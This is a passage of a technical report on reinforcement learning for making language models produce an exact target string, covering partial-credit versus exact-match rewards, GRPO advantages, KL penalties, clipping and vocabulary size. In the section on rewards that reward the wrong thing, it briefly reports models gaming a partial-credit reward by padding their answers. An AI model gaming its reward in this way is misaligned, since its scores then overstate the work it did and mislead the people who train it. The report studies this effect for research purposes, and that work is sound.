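A model can therefore learn from partial credit while its measured success rate is zero. But part of the difficulty came from the short token limit. In a second measurement with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the untrained model solved these problems 0.4% of the time, close to Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate on the film quote.

### Partial credit that depends on success

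Some rewards that look like partial credit still require the model to solve the whole problem at least occasionally. One common design scores an intermediate step by having the model finish the solution from that point several times and counting how often it succeeds, so every step scores zero if the model never succeeds from any of them.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested both kinds of reward on a graph puzzle. The model had to find a route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the puzzle before RL training, and neither exact-match rewards nor two methods that reward individual steps changed that.

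The researchers then had a stronger model complete the solutions. It solved the puzzle about 65% of the time, so about half of the steps received a non-zero score. The trained model still never solved the puzzle, and it often began to repeat characters. Using a second helper model with 85% accuracy gave no better results. The researchers suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model being trained.

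Edit distance and a fixed list of milestones don't need successes because someone has already put the answer into the scoring rule. Edit distance also takes little compute: comparing two 68-character strings takes a few thousand simple operations, whereas scoring steps by completing them takes a lot of extra generation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), those completions made up 91% of all generated tokens. The step reward was ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both methods could generate the same number of tokens.

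### Edit distance close to the target

With an edit-distance reward, one wrong letter in the film quote lowers the reward by only 1/68, to about 0.985, so correcting it adds little. Clay and colleagues suggest that this is why an SFT+ model trained on edit distance produced fewer exact matches than the same model trained on exact match.

Suppose a GRPO group of eight rollouts contains one perfect quote, six with a single wrong letter, and one unrelated output that scores 0.25 under a partial-credit reward. The perfect quote gets an advantage of 0.43 and each near miss gets 0.37, so training reinforces the mistakes almost as strongly as the correct text. Under an exact-match reward, the perfect quote would get 2.65 and every other output −0.38. If the group contained only perfect quotes and one-letter misses, dividing by the standard deviation would restore the full contrast even with partial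 credit.

A KL penalty makes small differences in reward matter even less. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting model writes the quote with "you're" 100 times as often as with "youre", the target spelling. The extra apostrophe lowers the partial-credit reward by 1/69, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy would still write "you're" about 87 times as often. An exact-match reward with the same $\beta$ would make "youre" about 220 times as common as "you're".

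However, near misses don't fully explain the 48.8% that Qwen3-1.7B reached. Its average edit-distance reward rose only to about 0.5, and it would have been close to 1 if most failures had been one letter away from the quote. Either many failures were nothing like the quote, or many successes came with extra text, which this reward penalises heavily.

### Edit distance far from the target

The edit distance between a long output and a short target is at least the difference in their lengths. An output longer than the quote can therefore score at most $68/|y|$, where $|y|$ is its length in characters. A 500-character reply that contains the whole quote scores 0.136, while the first half of the quote on its own scores 0.47. For a chat model that starts with long replies, the easiest way to gain reward is to write shorter ones, regardless of their wording.

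Even unrelated sentences share letters and spaces with the target, so a change that gains a few matching characters may not bring the model closer to the right words. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on training reasoning models, found a similar problem in software repair when the reward was the similarity between a proposed code change and a known correct one. Text similarity was an unreliable guide below about 0.5. Similarity in meaning, as judged by a language model, remained useful at low values and led to better repairs, but when the goal is to produce an exact string, a correct paraphrase still counts as a failure.

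*RMSWeb* (2026), on training models to operate websites, points out that a text-similarity measure scores "100" and "1000" as nearly the same, although they could be very different amounts in an order form. Exact matching has the opposite problem, because it scores a harmless difference in formatting as completely wrong. The method therefore checks first that the model chose the right type of action, then compares the important fields, and uses text similarity only within a matching field.

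Different measures of similarity can move in opposite directions during training. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reconstructing passages that might have been in their training data. The rewards measured shared vocabulary, the longest sequence of matching words in the right order, or the share of the passage's short phrases that appeared in the output. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, training raised average phrase coverage from 5% to only about 10%. On a set of Wikipedia articles, vocabulary overlap rose while phrase coverage and the longest matching sequence both fell. The rewards also gave credit for matching unrelated passages, to limit how much the model could learn about the true one, so these results don't show how close a model could get with a reward for matching only the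 true passage.

Similarity rewards can still work well when the goal is less strict than an exact copy. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to repair software, where a fix can work without matching the reference letter for letter, and compared a text-similarity reward with an exact-match one. The similarity reward produced a better repair model, while the average exact-match reward was still about zero at the end of training.

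### Partial credit that rewards the wrong thing

Models can game a partial-credit reward even when its checker never makes a mistake. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), small models had to name the features that were sufficient to explain a decision, and no others. The first reward gave more weight to including the right features than to leaving out the wrong ones. Within 25 training steps, the models were padding their answers. The reward rose by 0.012 while the share of answers with no unnecessary features fell from 58% to 33%. A corrected reward penalized every unnecessary feature and gave the most weight to a minimal answer.

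The length penalties in both film-quote rewards prevent similar padding. Without a penalty, a model rewarded for the number of target words in its output could get a higher reward by listing thousands of words.

Partial credit can also favour failed attempts that are further from a correct solution. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward for passing every test with one for the share of tests passed. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was much closer to the proper solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The partial-credit reward made the brute-force approach more likely and the better one less likely.

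For 57% of 392 problems on which no sampled program passed every test, training with partial credit would encourage at least one dead-end attempt and discourage at least one promising one. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final success rates were 40.9% with it and 40.6% without it. With a different model, exact match reached 46.4% and partial credit reached 44.2%.

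*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) also found no detectable gain from denser rewards. Qwen3-8B had to write programs that combined several operations. After training with credit for intermediate steps, its failed programs combined an average of 2.01 operations, up from 1.21 before training. But it solved only 20.2% of two-step problems within 64 attempts, compared with 20.4% before.

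These programming results don't transfer directly to target strings, because a programming problem can have several correct solutions and a target string has only one. A model can still get stuck on a different phrase that scores well. For example, "Life is like a box of chocolates" is a natural place to stop, but to score higher the model has to continue with words that match the rest of the quote.

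### Making the exact string worth more

The simplest fix is to add a bonus for an exact match. If half the reward comes from edit distance and half from an exact match, a one-letter mistake scores 0.49 instead of the 0.985 it would score with edit distance alone. The edit-distance half still gives the model something to learn from before its first exact match.

Fu and colleagues address a related flaw in milestone rewards. If each intermediate result earns a point, a failed solution that collects many of them can score higher than a correct solution that takes a shortcut. Their method gives every point to any solution that reaches the final answer. They prove that the best policies under this reward are the same as those under exact match, if some policy can always reach the answer. The AIME reward likewise gives 1 for the correct answer, whichever milestones the solution reached.

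Another option is to use partial credit only at the start of training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with a reward equal to the share of tests its programs passed, then rewarded only programs that passed them all. The paper presents this warm-up as a way to learn tasks the starting model never solves. The warm-up also made learning faster and steadier on tasks with a small but non-zero success rate. Li and colleagues tried a similar switch after 256 of 768 steps and found no clear advantage over exact match throughout.

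For a known string, the reward could also count the correct tokens at the start of the output, stopping at the first mistake. In the earlier example of five tokens with a 10% chance each, only one rollout in 100,000 produces the whole string, but one in ten gets the first token right and receives some reward. As that token becomes more common, the model gets more chances to try the second. An extremely unlikely first token would still block this process. Fu and colleagues note that rewarding every such prefix comes close to imitating the reference text token by token, so this reward has much in common with supervised fine-tuning.

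Researchers can check whether a partial-credit reward is helping before the first hit. Li and colleagues made a single update from groups with no fully correct program and found that, on average, the probability of a known correct solution barely changed. The same check works for a target string, whose log probability, $\log p$, can be computed by teacher forcing. If the edit-distance reward rises over several updates while $\log p$ stays flat, the model is learning to write strings that resemble the target without becoming more likely to produce the target itself.

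## Why training stalls or becomes unstable when the target is rare

A model that occasionally produces the target can still appear to learn nothing for a long time. For a single choice with one rewarded option, the update formula gives the length of the stall. In practice, a few rollouts that happen to produce the target can also dominate an update, and clipping or the KL penalty can limit how much the target's probability rises.

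### The escape time for a single choice

Suppose a model picks one option from a list and earns 1 for the target and 0 for anything else. Each option has a score, its logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient of the average reward on the logit of option $a$:

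$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, which equals the target's probability $p$. The gradient on the target's logit is therefore $p(1-p)$, or about one millionth for a one-in-a-million target.

The small factor then enters a second time, because raising the target's logit by a small amount $\delta$ raises its probability by only $p(1-p)\,\delta$. With very small steps along the exact gradient, known as gradient flow, the probability grows as

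$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $c$ lies between 1 and 2, depending on how the other options share the remaining probability. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derive this expression with $c = 2$ for the slowest point of a plateau in a two-option problem. While $p$ is small, the solution is

$$\frac{1}{p(t)} = \frac{1}{p_0} - c\,t$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. The target becomes common after a time of about $1/(c\,p_0)$, where one unit of time is a step with a learning rate of 1. Halfway through the wait, $p$ has only doubled, and at 90% of the wait it is ten times its starting value. A reward curve with this shape looks flat for most of the run and then climbs steeply, as Qwen2-7B's did after its 40-step plateau on the film quote.

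If the model starts by choosing uniformly among $K$ options, the formula gives a wait on the order of $K$ steps. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that training on some problems plateaus for this long even with exact gradients.

Supervised fine-tuning drops one factor of $p$ from the gradient on the target's logit, leaving $1-p$, so the probability grows exponentially and the wait is about $\ln(1/p_0)/c$. For a one-in-a-million target, the wait is about $14/c$ instead of $10^6/c$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the contrast on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. An image classifier trained with a reward of 1 for the right label made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of samples per image. The same classifier improved steadily with the ordinary supervised loss.

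If two runs have the same length and step size, $1/p$ should fall by a similar amount in both. In the exact-match film-quote runs by Clay and colleagues, which offer a rough check, it fell by 198 for Qwen3-1.7B (from 208 to 10) and by 182 for Qwen2-1.5B (from 323 to 141). The similarity could be a coincidence, since the starting value of 323 was estimated from about 31 hits and the runs used different models.

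The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, but most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. With exact gradients, Adam would cancel much of the slowdown. But it can't shorten the wait for a first hit, because a batch without hits has no gradient to rescale.

### From one choice to a string

For a string, let $P$ be the product of the token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$. The gradient on the logit of the $t$-th target token is

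$$P\,(1-p_t)$$

The probability of the whole string scales every token's gradient, however likely that token is by itself. In a string of five tokens, each with a probability of 10%, the gradient on one token's logit would be 0.09 if the reward depended on that token alone. When all five have to match, the gradient is 0.000009, because the other four are all correct only once in 10,000 attempts.

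A string's length slightly offsets its rarity, because the logits of all its tokens rise together. A string of five tokens, each with a 10% probability, has a probability of one in 100,000. If each token has its own independent logits, training raises the string's probability from this low starting point about four times as fast as it would for a single option that starts equally rare. But each additional token with a 10% probability makes the string ten times rarer.

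In a real network, all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. Schaul and colleagues show that this sharing can lengthen plateaus when a network learns several tasks at once. Progress on the task that is ahead sets the others back, so they later start from an even lower probability. This could matter when each of several prompts has a different target string.

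### A lone success in a large group

The number of hits in a batch of $N$ rollouts averages $Np$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{Np}$. With 256 rollouts and a starting probability of 0.48%, a batch averages 1.2 hits with a standard deviation of 1.1. For a one-in-a-million string, the standard deviation is about 62 times the average, because almost every batch has no hits and a rare one has a single hit.

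GRPO magnifies the lone hit. With one success in a group of $G$, the mean reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the hit's advantage is

$$\frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

When only one rollout in a group hits the target, its advantage is 2.65 for a group of 8, 7.9 for a group of 64 and 16 for a group of 256. These values vary slightly between implementations. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares each of 16 rollouts with the mean of the other 15 and divides by the sample standard deviation, which gives a lone hit an advantage of 4 instead of 3.9.

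The magnification shortens the stall but doesn't remove it. When the target is rare, a fraction $Gp$ of the groups contain a hit, so the average push towards the target is $\sqrt{G-1}$ times what it would be without the division, but still proportional to $p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calculates that, with very large groups, GRPO multiplies the plain gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about 1,000 for a one-in-a-million target. A group would need around a million rollouts to get this increase.

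The paper's own method, MaxRL, divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation, which raises a lone hit's advantage in a group of 64 from 7.9 to 63. *ANCORA* (2026) uses the same scaling to train a model on problems that it sets for itself. With unlimited rollouts, MaxRL would follow the gradient of $\log p$, as fine-tuning does. *SERA* (2026) gives the average update for a finite number $N$ as

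$$\big[1-(1-p)^{N-1}\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

For a one-in-a-million string and 64 rollouts, the bracketed term is 0.000063. *SERA* recommends giving more rollouts to prompts with low success rates, but a run with only one prompt has no other prompts to take them from.

Large, rare updates are less harmful for an exact string than for most tasks, because every hit contains the same text and pushes the model in the same direction. The side effects vary more from hit to hit. If the reward accepts the string anywhere in the output, a lone hit also reinforces whatever text surrounded it. In a group of 64, the negative advantages of the 63 misses add up to the same size as the hit's positive advantage, so the update also makes 63 ordinary outputs less likely. Adam's momentum then keeps moving the weights in the same direction for about ten more updates, even if those updates contain no hits.

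A batch without hits is harmless if every rollout gets the same reward and the baseline is the group's own average, because every advantage is then zero. PPO uses a predicted baseline, and prediction errors give misses non-zero advantages. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes PPO's instability to such updates on prompts where every response is wrong. Using edit distance as the reward causes a similar problem in GRPO. Unrelated outputs get slightly different scores, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages.

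Uninformative updates can do a lot of damage to a model. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. By step 400, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 86% to about 32%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from about 65% to 62%. With random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, all the benchmark scores collapsed.

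Some training systems use dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses it to concentrate on prompts of intermediate difficulty. If the system also draws replacements until the batch is full, a rare target can stop the run before its first update. When each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the target, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 contains a hit.

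### Rare tokens and clipping

The gradient $p(1-p)$ is the probability $p$ that the model samples a token, multiplied by the size of the update when it does, $1-p$. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) stresses that, because of the first factor, policy gradients averaged over samples barely update unlikely tokens. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient from one sampled token is roughly proportional to the second factor, so a sampled token with a probability of 1% produces a gradient about 100 times as large as one with a probability of 99%.

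One experiment tested how tokens of different probabilities affected updates to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M while it learned logic puzzles. An update that used only tokens with probabilities below 25% changed the model in nearly the same way as an update that used all tokens. The probabilities of tokens above 75% changed more when the update excluded those tokens than when it used only them. In the full update, all the likely tokens with positive advantages should have become more likely, but slightly fewer than half did. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that the gradient from tokens below 20% was about four times as large as the full gradient, and described this signal as powerful but potentially unstable.

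One remedy, from Yang and colleagues, is to multiply each token's advantage by $\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, so that unlikely tokens count for less. It improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's results on the puzzles by 35.9%. When the target string is rare, though, it would weaken the update to the token that makes the string rare.

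PPO's clipping rule also limits how fast a rare token's probability can rise. The rule uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled the rollout, and *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) gives the usual range for this ratio as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a rewarded token's ratio passes 1.2, the token contributes no more gradient until the next batch of rollouts. A token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but a token at 0.01% reaches it at 0.012%. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, found that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

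How much clipping limits a string's growth depends on whether many of its tokens are unlikely or only one is. If nine tokens are all unlikely, each token's probability can grow by 20% in one round, which multiplies the string's probability by 5.2. If a single token at 0.01% makes the string rare, the string's probability can grow by only 20% a round. Reaching 50% then takes about 47 rounds, and the string must be sampled at least once in each. Clipping matters only if the run makes several updates from the same rollouts, because the ratio of new to old probability is exactly 1 for every token at the first update.

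*DAPO* raises the upper limit and keeps the lower one unchanged, a change known as Clip-Higher. An upper limit of 1.28, as used in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, reduces the 47 rounds to 35. *DCPO* (2025) instead widens the range for less likely tokens, after finding that clipping affected a growing share of tokens late in training.

Researchers mostly use Clip-Higher to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy measures how varied the model's outputs are, and is near zero when the model nearly always writes the same text. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, describes a feedback loop in which clipping suppresses rare tokens, which lowers entropy, so the model explores less and entropy falls further. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Clip-Higher delayed the collapse in one project but didn't prevent it. When the goal is a single string, entropy on the training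 prompt should end up near zero, so a collapse is a problem only if it happens before the model has started to produce the target regularly.

### How weak the KL penalty has to be

Because the KL penalty limits the rise in the target's odds to a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ when the reward is 1, the target can reach a probability of one half only if

$$\beta \le \frac{1}{\ln\big((1-p_0)/p_0\big)}$$

| Starting probability | Largest $\beta$ for a 50% success rate | Largest $\beta$ for a 99% success rate |
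|---|---|---|
| 3.52% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.48% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| One in a million | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| One in a trillion | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| $2.84 \times 10^{-41}$ (the fox sentence under uniform guessing) | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The threshold falls only with the logarithm of the starting probability. A $\beta$ of 0.01 would allow a 99% success rate even for the fox sentence, which uniform guessing would never find, so for very implausible strings the penalty is a much smaller obstacle than the sampling. GRPO raises the threshold further if it applies the penalty separately from the normalised rewards. At a success rate of one half, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles both the reward and the 50% threshold.

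In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive a similar formula for a model that finds routes through a graph. They trained a one-layer model on a graph of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on its training routes but ended up giving only one route for each pair of points. Stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered accuracy.

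A penalty weak enough to let the model learn the string also lets it change in other ways. At $\beta = 0.036$, a divergence of about 28 lowers the score by only 1 point, so any policy that always earns the full reward with a smaller divergence scores better than the starting model, whatever else it writes. The penalty also usually applies only to the prompts in the training set, so in a run with one prompt it doesn't directly limit how the model changes on other prompts.

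*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy et al., 2022) reports this trade-off in models rewarded for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Without the penalty, the models easily earned high rewards, but their text became less natural, as measured by its lower probability under a separate language model.

### Settling on the wrong output

A policy that almost always gives the same answer learns very slowly, even if the answer is wrong. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that as the probability of one outcome approaches 1, the policy gradient shrinks in proportion to the total probability of all other outcomes. If 99.99% of outputs are the same refusal, the gradient is of the order of 0.0001.

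An exact-match reward gives no credit for a wrong output, so it doesn't draw the model towards one, although the model may already favour one when training starts. Partial credit can teach the model to settle on a wrong output during training. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to walk through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to an easily reached safe square and 0 for failing. With GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, the network learned within a few updates to go to the safe square every time and stopped solving mazes. In further tests with RLOO, a safe-square reward of 0.3 or more always led to this collapse, while at 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square. Adding a bonus for high entropy didn't help.

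With an edit-distance reward, the first half of the film quote, which scores 0.47, could play the part of the safe square.

Mei and colleagues analyse a smaller example with three options that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the options start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, the average reward is 0.149. The gradient is then 0.0085 on the best option's logit and 0.038 on the second-best option's, more than four times as large. The policy comes to favour the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it, even with exact gradients. If the best option starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, training converges quickly. A quote with one wrong letter has the same advantage over the exact quote if the model initially writes the wrong version more often.

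Stalling can be worse when the model makes several choices in a row. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems in which the best action's logit falls for a long time before it rises. That fall can't happen with exact gradients and an exact-match reward for a single string, because the gradient on each target token's logit, $P(1-p_t)$, is never negative.

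Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the three-option trap to the worst option, which keeps the average reward below 0.9. The second-best option therefore still has a positive advantage, and its probability keeps growing. Their method gives less weight to outputs with negative advantages, especially rare ones, and escapes from the same starting point much faster. They also construct a case with shared weights in which the method can get stuck.

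In the maze, Arora and colleagues got better results by maximising logarithms of probabilities, an objective they take from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The gradient stays large near a wrong answer because it is divided by the probability of success. But if a sampled batch contains no successes, the part of the update that rewards them is still zero.

### Telling the failures apart

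There is little direct evidence on implausible strings. The film-quote experiment is the only one in this report that trains a model to produce a fixed string, and its target is a famous line. The evidence on clipping, rare tokens and saturated policies comes from mazes, puzzles and mathematics, so the signs in the table below are partly predictions from the formulas.

A reward curve can also look flat while the model is improving. Clay and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B's exact-match curve as completely flat, although its hit rate rose to 10%. The target's log probability, $\log p$, is a more sensitive measure. If it is rising, plotting $1/p$ against the number of updates gives a rough forecast of when the model will leave the plateau, since under plain gradient steps the line should be straight and reach zero at about that time.

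| Failure | Reward | Entropy | KL from the starting model | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hits | Exactly zero | Unchanged | Near zero | Compare $1/p$ with the rollout budget; fine-tune first or train in stages |
| Slow escape | Occasional hits, then a sudden rise | Flat, then falling | Rises slowly at first | Train for longer; give rare hits more weight |
| Noise from lone hits | Jumps and falls back | Erratic | Jumps after a hit | Lower the learning rate; use more rollouts per update; cap the advantage |
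| Clipping | Rises slowly despite regular hits | Falls slowly, or early if common outputs take over | Low | Check which tokens hit the limit; raise the upper limit or make fewer updates per batch |
| KL penalty too strong | Levels off below 1 | Levels off above zero | Levels off | Lower $\beta$ below the threshold |
| Settled on a wrong output | Stuck at zero or at a partial-credit score | Near zero | Constant, and high if training caused the collapse | Return to an earlier checkpoint; pay less for the wrong output |
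| Drift on other prompts | High | Near zero on the training prompt | May look normal on the training prompt | Test other prompts and include them in the penalty; stop earlier |

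## How the number of available actions affects convergence

When a language model is trained to produce one exact string, the number of available tokens matters mainly because it can change how likely that string is at the start of training. Language models choose from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while a video game may have only a dozen actions, and researchers have often blamed this difference for slow or unstable training.

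### What counts as an action

"Action space" usually means the set of tokens available at each step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that most methods keep the whole vocabulary available. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

Some researchers treat the whole output as one action, so the action space is the set of all possible strings. In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens and sequences of 256 tokens, which gives $32{,}016^{256}$ possible sequences, a number with 1,154 digits. They blame the size of this number for instability in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method reduces the count to $32{,}016 \times 256$, or about 8.2 million, by estimating a value for each token instead of each string. But a trained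 model gives almost all of the possible strings practically no probability, so the number of strings is a poor guide to how long it takes to find a particular one.

The action space can also be a fixed menu, such as a list of ten prompts. A bandit is a learner that makes one choice at a time from such a menu. It usually starts with no preference, so each of $K$ entries has a starting probability of $1/K$, and the number of entries determines how rare the target is.

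### A smaller vocabulary makes a longer string

The film quote used by Clay and colleagues contains only lowercase letters and spaces. A model that wrote one character at a time would need just 27 symbols but would take 68 steps to write the quote. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 16 steps.

| Unit | Options per step | Steps | Possible strings of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
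| Tokens | 50,000 | 16 | $10^{75}$ |
| Characters | 27 | 68 | $10^{97}$ |
| Binary digits, five per character | 2 | 340 | $10^{102}$ |

Switching from a sequence of 16 tokens to one of 68 characters cuts the number of options per step by a factor of about 1,900 but multiplies the number of possible strings by $10^{22}$. Tokenisers give common words their own tokens, so most 68-character strings, which are gibberish, can't be written in 16 tokens.

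None of these counts gives the probability that a trained model produces the quote. Suppose a token model and a character model assign the same probability to every text, including 0.48% to the quote, the starting rate of Qwen3-1.7B. The average probability is then 72% per token for the token model and 92% per character for the character model. Both models need about 208 samples on average to produce the quote once.

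The smaller vocabulary could slow the learning that follows. If every position has independent scores and each step contributes equally to the string's rarity, the character model's probability of producing the quote initially rises about a third as fast as that of the model with the larger vocabulary. This is only a rough guide, because a real network shares its weights between positions.

### The dispute over machine translation

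The argument about action spaces began in machine translation. Researchers trained a model on translated sentences, then used reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that were already likely after pretraining. They simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most likely at the start earned 1, and everything else earned 0. Within 100,000 updates, the target became the most likely token only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly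 changed even after a million updates.

Part of the problem was that all the rewards were zero or positive. Whenever the policy sampled one of the ten common tokens, the update made that token more likely, even though a better one existed. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting concentration of probability the peakiness effect. It appeared even when every token earned the same reward. The average update was then zero, but a single update still reduced the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

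They then trained a real German-to-English model. Reinforcement learning raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and a constant reward, which carries no information about quality, raised it to 30.72. They concluded that the gain might have little to do with the reward. Their explanations included the size of the vocabulary, the scarcity of rewarded translations and the model's habit of sampling what it already considers likely. Their experiments didn't separate these causes.

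In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that the earlier experiments had left out standard techniques and given the model little to learn. They subtracted the average reward, so that below-average translations became less likely, and varied the sampling temperature. They also tried adapting a model to a dataset it hadn't trained on.

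| Training method | BLEU on the new dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| Plain policy gradient | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with an average-reward baseline, temperature 0.95 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, which compares five translations of each sentence | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.38 |

The constant reward made the model's distribution more concentrated than any other method did, but it didn't improve the translations. Concentration therefore can't explain the gains of up to 6.7 points. On a dataset the model had already been trained on, the gains were only about half a point, which could explain why Choshen and colleagues saw so little difference between a real reward and a constant one.

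Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that a higher temperature and a baseline each moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. This shows that low-ranked tokens can rise, but not that they can reach first place. More exploration didn't always help. On the new dataset, a temperature of 1.2 gave a lower BLEU score than 0.8. Both sides agreed that all these methods would fail from a random starting policy, because no sampled translation would earn a reward.

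### A direct test of vocabulary size

Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, compared models with 1,000 output tokens against models with 17,000 to 31,000. They trained the models to translate four languages into English, first on translated sentences and then with reinforcement learning.

| Source language | Large vocabulary: BLEU before and after | Gain | 1,000 tokens: BLEU before and after | Gain |
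|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 → 25.67 | 0.60 | 21.83 → 23.23 | 1.40 |
| Czech | 15.16 → 15.33 | 0.17 | 13.79 → 14.62 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 16.67 → 16.90 | 0.23 | 14.63 → 15.73 | 1.10 |
| Turkish | 12.76 → 12.98 | 0.22 | 10.37 → 11.96 | 1.59 |

The small-vocabulary models gained about four times as much on average as the large-vocabulary models. But they started lower in every language, and after reinforcement learning they were still worse than the large-vocabulary models had been before it. Some of their larger gain may be because weaker models have more mistakes to correct.

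The researchers also checked where each model ranked the correct next token before and after reinforcement learning, using 700,000 predictions. The increase in correct tokens ranked first was more than twice as large with the small vocabulary as with the large one. Correct tokens also became less common at 83 of the first 100 ranks with the small vocabulary, compared with 2 for the large one, which suggests that the small-vocabulary model promoted tokens from much further down. But the two rankings aren't directly comparable, because rank 100 is in the top 10% of a 1,000-token vocabulary and in about the top 0.3% of a 30,000-token one.

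The small-vocabulary model's outputs were also slightly more varied at the start, as measured by entropy adjusted for vocabulary size, so its samples may have included more alternatives to compare by reward. The experiment shows that changing the vocabulary can change how much a translation model gains from reinforcement learning, but not that having fewer options was the reason.

### Similar tokens that learn together

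Yehudai and colleagues then looked for a way to get the same benefit without changing the vocabulary. They simulated a task with ten actions, where the correct action was always one of the same two, depending on the situation. They made 400 copies of each action, so the network had 4,000 outputs, but a random choice was still right one time in ten.

In some versions, the copies started with identical weights in the network's last layer. These networks learned faster than ones whose copies started with different random weights, and faster still if the last layer stayed fixed during training. Networks with a fixed random last layer did not learn at all. Identical starting weights let a success with one copy raise the probability of the other 399, without indicating in advance which action was correct.

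If every action has $m$ equally likely copies, each with its own independent score, the update formula makes each update to a copy's score $m$ times smaller. With the same learning rate, the policy takes $m$ times as long to learn, even though the chance of a correct choice hasn't changed. A large vocabulary can slow learning this way in translation, where several words may do equally well. An exact string usually has just one correct token at each step, so there are few or no copies to learn separately.

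To apply this idea to translation, the researchers replaced the last layer's weights with those of BERT, an earlier language model that was trained on far more text and places related words close together. With BERT's weights held fixed, the final scores averaged 1.5 BLEU points higher than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. About 1.1 points of that advantage existed before reinforcement learning began, but the gain during reinforcement learning also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.65 points. Reinforcement learning therefore became more effective even though the number of available actions, the vocabulary of about 30,500 tokens, stayed the same.

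### Methods that mask unlikely tokens

Other methods keep the vocabulary but block most tokens at each step. A mask sets the probabilities of the blocked tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

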